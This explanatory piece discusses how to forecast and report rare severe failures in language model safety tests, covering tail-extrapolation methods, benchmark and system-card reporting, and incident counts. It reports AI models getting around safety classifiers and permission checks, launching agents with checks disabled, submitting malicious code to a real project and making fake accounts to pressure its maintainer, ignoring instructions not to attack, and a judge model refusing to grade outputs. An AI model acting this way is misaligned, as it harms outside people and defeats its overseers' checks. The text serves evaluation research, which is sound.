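A model that receives millions of queries will get some that are riskier than any in the evaluation. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict how risky the worst one will be. They estimate each test query's probability p of producing the harmful behavior and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). They plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, fit a straight line, and extend it to rarer queries.

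Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 queries have a probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4, and on the straight line it does so again with each factor of ten. The forecast is about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000. If the 1-in-1,000 probability were 10^(−4.5) instead, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 0.3%.

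Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For four versions of Claude, they used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. To save computation, most tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence instead of any harmful answer. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method.

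A smaller experiment used 100 to 500 responses per query and counted any that contained a key term for the substance. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query's probability would exceed one half.

The researchers also forecast the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behavior when the model answers each once:

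1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The chance of at least one severe failure can be high even if no single query is risky. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of causing one, the chance is 63%. Forecasts from 1,000 queries had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

Angell and colleagues combined this approach with their own estimates, which count any answer that the judge considers harmful. They randomly assigned 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases to an evaluation set and used it to predict the chance that the highest risk among n queries from the rest would exceed a given level. The predictions were accurate, but they used the observed distribution without extending its tail, so the predicted chance of exceeding the highest risk in the evaluation set is always zero.

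The forecasts by Jones and colleagues extend beyond the observed queries, but they depend on only ten data points and on the sample being large enough to reach the true tail. The largest deployments in the tests were at most about a thousand times the size of the evaluation, far short of the billions of queries popular models receive. The method also assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, an assumption that fails if attackers adapt to the model or people start using it in new ways.

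## Reporting the results

An average harm score of about 1 could come from a test in which two of 2,000 outputs were disastrous, or from one in which every output did minor harm. Readers can tell these apart only if the evaluator publishes the number of outputs at each severity level. Most safety benchmarks don't grade severity, so evaluators who use them can't publish these counts.

### What benchmarks publish

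Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 94% mention uncertainty, but typically in a disclaimer. The benchmarks usually report a single percentage without an interval, though some give 95% confidence intervals and a few repeat their runs or vary the wording of their prompts.

Yu and colleagues examine one such percentage, the refusal rate on AIR 2024, a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies. The benchmark scores a refusal as 1, an ambiguous answer as 0.5 and harmful compliance as 0, but its main measure is the share of responses that score 1. If the refusal rate is 89%, the other 11% of responses could be all ambiguous, all harmful or a mix of the two.

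Averaging several benchmarks makes severe failures even harder to see. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues scored 24 language models in 2024 on five benchmarks, put every result on a scale from 0 to 1 and took the plain mean. Better accuracy on multiple-choice questions about social bias can therefore offset harmful answers about chemical weapons. The mean also gives each benchmark the same weight, regardless of its size or the severity of the failures it measures. If the evaluator uses every prompt, one answer in the smallest benchmark, which has 100 prompts, affects the overall score about 390 times as much as one answer in a benchmark with 38,961.

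A report should also state how many outputs the judge failed to score. Kaiyom and colleagues tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge and found that it often refused to grade harmful outputs. It returned a usable score for only 72.8% of one weak model's answers to a set of harmful requests. The researchers chose two other judges, which graded at least 99.8% of the same answers. An evaluator who keeps a judge that refuses, and drops the outputs it didn't grade, removes some of the worst outputs from the data before computing any estimate.

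### What system cards publish

A system card is a developer's report on a new model and its safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model. While monitoring the model's use inside the company, Anthropic caught it working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and launching other agents with permission checks disabled. According to the card's executive summary, these lapses occurred in "fewer than 0.01%" of monitored completions.

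The executive summary doesn't give the number of lapses, the number of completions or an interval for this figure. Its only error bars are for accuracy on factual questions. The figure would fit either one lapse in 20,000 completions or 900 in 10 million, and a true rate of 0.02% would be plausible in the first case but not the second. The figure also pools two behaviors that could differ in severity.

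Counts are more useful even when they are small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes a result from the card for the next version. In an exercise on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished the task within 16 hours without the model. From these two counts, a reader can calculate a 95% interval of 54% to 96%. The result measures the model's usefulness for a sensitive task, but a reader could calculate an interval for a failure rate in the same way from the number of failures and the number of trials.

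Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model's biological capabilities fall short of the company's next risk threshold, but objects that it is unclear what result would have crossed it. Unless a developer fixes the threshold before the test, readers can't know whether it would have chosen the same one after a worse result.

### Counting incidents

In July 2026, the UK AISI tested AI agents with internet access on simulated hacking challenges, and some acted against real people and organizations. The published counts depend on the unit counted. UK AISI's incident report, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, lists 19 instances of unsanctioned action in 122 attempts. According to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, agents targeted real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment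 of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers only the company's model Mythos 5, which took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs.

Dividing these counts gives 16%, 8% and 21%. The first is not a share of attempts if one attempt can contain several instances. The third is the most useful for judging Mythos 5, and its 95% interval runs from 10% to 36%. That interval assumes independent runs and applies only to these challenges under these conditions, which included disabled cyber safeguards.

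None of the three percentages reflects severity. In one of the nine runs, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. Suppose an evaluator scored this run 1,000, the other eight 1, and the remaining 34 runs 0. The average over all 43 runs would be about 23, and one run would account for 99% of it. A single case in 43 runs gives an interval of 0.06% to 12% for the rate of such attacks. Both the average and the rate are therefore very imprecise, and readers learn more from a description of the attack.

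The score also depends on whether it measures actual harm or the harm the agent attempted. AISI (2026) called the attack a serious incident although it caused no real-world harm. The run might get a 0 if it is scored by its actual consequences, but it might be the worst in the test if it is scored by what would have happened had the maintainer accepted the code. A report needs to state which kind of harm its scores measure.

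Averaging over different test conditions can also mislead. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the attack in a simulation and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every observed sample. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples. A pooled rate would not describe either condition. The researchers also report that they left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognized the simulation too often, so readers can see that its absence isn't evidence of good behavior.

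*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) groups the actions into four categories: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching restricted data, and getting around the limits of a web tool. Anthropic describes severity in words, calling the real-world impact minimal and the behavior significantly less severe than its earlier cybersecurity incidents. That comparison is helpful, but the four categories could differ widely in potential harm. To calculate a rate for each category, a reader needs the number of cases in it and the number of runs Anthropic searched.

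The choice of denominator can change a rate by a factor of thousands. Defense One (2026) reported three of those earlier incidents in 141,006 evaluations, or 2.1 per 100,000. Anthropic later found a fourth and widened its search to about 481 million transcripts (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Four incidents in 481 million is a rate about 2,600 times lower. The wider search included many tests unrelated to hacking, so most of the added transcripts offered little opportunity for such an incident.

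A better denominator is the number of runs in which the failure could have happened, which here means the hacking tests with a working internet connection. Even then, the four incidents would not be independent, because they all occurred in evaluations built by one partner, after a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet.

### A report for model A

The table is a complete report on the sample from model A that had two severe failures. The model, prompts, judge checks and failure descriptions are invented.

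| Item | Result for model A |
|---|---|
| Severity scale, fixed before the test | 0: no harm; 1: brief inconvenience or small loss; 10: moderate harm; 100: serious but reversible harm; 1,000: death or permanent disability. Scores measure the likely harm if the user acts on the output. |
| Severe-failure threshold, fixed before the test | Any score above 100 |
| Independent trials | 2,000 outputs, each from a different prompt drawn at random from recorded use |
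| Outputs at each level | 0: 1,900; 1: 98; 10: none; 100: none; 1,000: 2; unscored: none |
| Sample mean | 1.049 |
| Severe-failure rate | 2 in 2,000, or 0.1% (95% interval 0.012% to 0.36%) |
| Expected harm, 95% interval | 0.15 to 3.74, given a maximum score of 1,000 |
| Share of total harm from the two highest scores | 95% |
| Typical harm, excluding severe failures (median-of-means, 24 blocks) | 0.05 |
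| Judge checks | The judge flagged 12 outputs as severe; people confirmed 2 and rescored 10. They found no severe failures in 200 random unflagged outputs. In a separate check, the judge flagged 180 of 200 known severe failures. |
| Severe failures per million uses | About 1,000 (95% interval 120 to 3,600), if the test prompts resemble use |
| Severe failure 1 | A user described symptoms of a stroke, and the model advised waiting until the next day to see a doctor. |
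| Severe failure 2 | A user asked for cleaning advice, and the model recommended mixing products that produce a toxic gas. |

The intervals for the severe-failure rate and for expected harm are calculated as if the judge missed no severe failures. In the separate check, it missed 10% of the known ones. If it missed the same share in this test, the estimated rate rises to 0.11%, and the upper limits rise to about 0.40% for the rate and 4.1 for expected harm. The review of 200 unflagged outputs was too small to show whether it did. The review found no severe failures, but the 95% upper limit on the share of unflagged outputs that are severe failures is still 1.5%, 15 times the measured rate.

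Readers who want to repeat the test need more details. Yu and colleagues recommend recording the exact model version, access date, settings, judge version and scoring rubric, since even small changes to a prompt can alter safety judgments. These details can go in an appendix.

Converting the rate to failures per million uses makes it easier to grasp, but the result depends on where the prompts came from. Suppose the evaluator tested only harmful requests, one real use in 1,000 involves such a request, and all other uses are safe. The same 0.1% failure rate would then mean one severe failure per million uses instead of 1,000. Yu and colleagues combined benchmark failure rates with estimates of how often harmful requests occur in real use, and found that the resulting risk could differ about tenfold between systems with similar scores. They recommend terms such as "observed frequency" for benchmark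 results, because "probability" can lead readers to generalize too far.

They also suggest treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in deployment and adding a safety margin, as engineers do. This makes sense when the test may have missed whole kinds of failure. It doesn't work for the raw failure rate on a test made up of harmful requests, because that rate will usually be higher than the rate in ordinary use. However, long conversations can make the risk in deployment higher than the measured rate, and 68% of the benchmarks in the review test only isolated, single-turn exchanges.

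### Reporting a test with no severe failures

In 13.5% of tests, A's sample contains no severe failure. An evaluator could then write:

"Model A produced no severe failures and has an expected harm of 0.05 (95% interval 0.04 to 0.06)."

The first half is true of the sample, but the interval is far below A's expected harm of 1.049. A better sentence is:

"None of 2,000 outputs was a severe failure. Each output came from a different prompt drawn at random from recorded use. The 95% upper limit on the severe-failure rate is therefore 0.15%, or 1,500 per million similar uses."

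The second version gives the number of trials, the source of the prompts and the highest rate the test could not rule out. A reader who would not accept 1,500 deaths or permanent disabilities per million uses will see that the test was too small.

The bad sentence would satisfy much of the official advice. The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends a standard error or an interval, and the sentence includes one. Applying NIST's distinction between a fixed benchmark and the wider population of questions wouldn't expose the problem either, because the evaluator could correctly say that the interval is meant for the wider population. Both documents are guidance rather than law. For rare failures, guidance would also have to recommend reporting the number of severe failures and an interval that remains valid when that number is zero.

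Reports on monitoring also need to give the number of completions covered and the monitor's sensitivity, so that readers can estimate how common failures could be. Anthropic states in the Fable 5.1 card that its monitoring found no overtly malicious actions. If the monitoring had covered 10 million independent completions and could catch half of all such actions, the 95% upper limit on their rate would be 0.6 per million completions. With 10,000 completions and the same sensitivity, it would be 600 per million.

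### Leaderboards and misuse

One objection to reports like the one for model A is that they are too long for a leaderboard, which has to compare dozens of models at a glance. But a leaderboard needs only three of the entries:

| | Severe failures | Sample mean | 95% interval for expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 in 2,000 | 1.05 | 0.15 to 3.74 |
| Model B | 0 in 2,000 | 0.20 | 0.18 to 2.12 |

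The order of A and B is worth printing as long as readers can see how uncertain it is. The intervals overlap almost completely, but the sample mean still ranks the two models correctly in about 81% of tests. A cautious leaderboard would mark the order as unresolved, though a leaderboard full of unresolved pairs may be of little use. Checking another 18,000 outputs from each model for severe failures would settle the order in most cases, and showing the uncertainty gives developers a reason to pay for those checks.

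A longer report can also become a formality. Yu and colleagues warn that severity scales and safety margins, including the ones they propose, could serve "compliance theater". A developer could fill in every row with results from prompts that rarely provoke failures. Having outside reviewers choose the prompts, or at least see how the developer chose them, protects against this better than adding rows.

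The other objection is that details of severe failures may help people cause harm. Anthropic withheld the names of the organizations affected by its models' unintended actions, partly to avoid exposing vulnerabilities in their systems, and described each case in less detail for the same reason, but it notified every government agency involved. For the July test, a small number of researchers at UK AISI and Anthropic could analyze the full transcripts, while a larger group could see redacted ones. UK AISI is also sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review, according to Järviniemi and colleagues.

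This tiered access resolves most of the objection, because the parts of a report that matter most for statistics are rarely dangerous. Counts, denominators and severity levels don't explain how to repeat an attack. A short description of a failure can be harmless too. Kaiyom and colleagues report that GPT-4 Turbo refused all but one of 100 obviously unsafe prompts, and that the exception asked for an email persuading strangers to send money. That description is more informative than a score of 0.99 and contains nothing a fraudster wouldn't already know.

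A table of failure rates by topic and type of attack is riskier to publish than overall counts, because it would show an attacker which combination to try first. An evaluator can publish the counts by severity level for the whole test and give the table, the prompts and the full transcripts only to the developer and independent reviewers.
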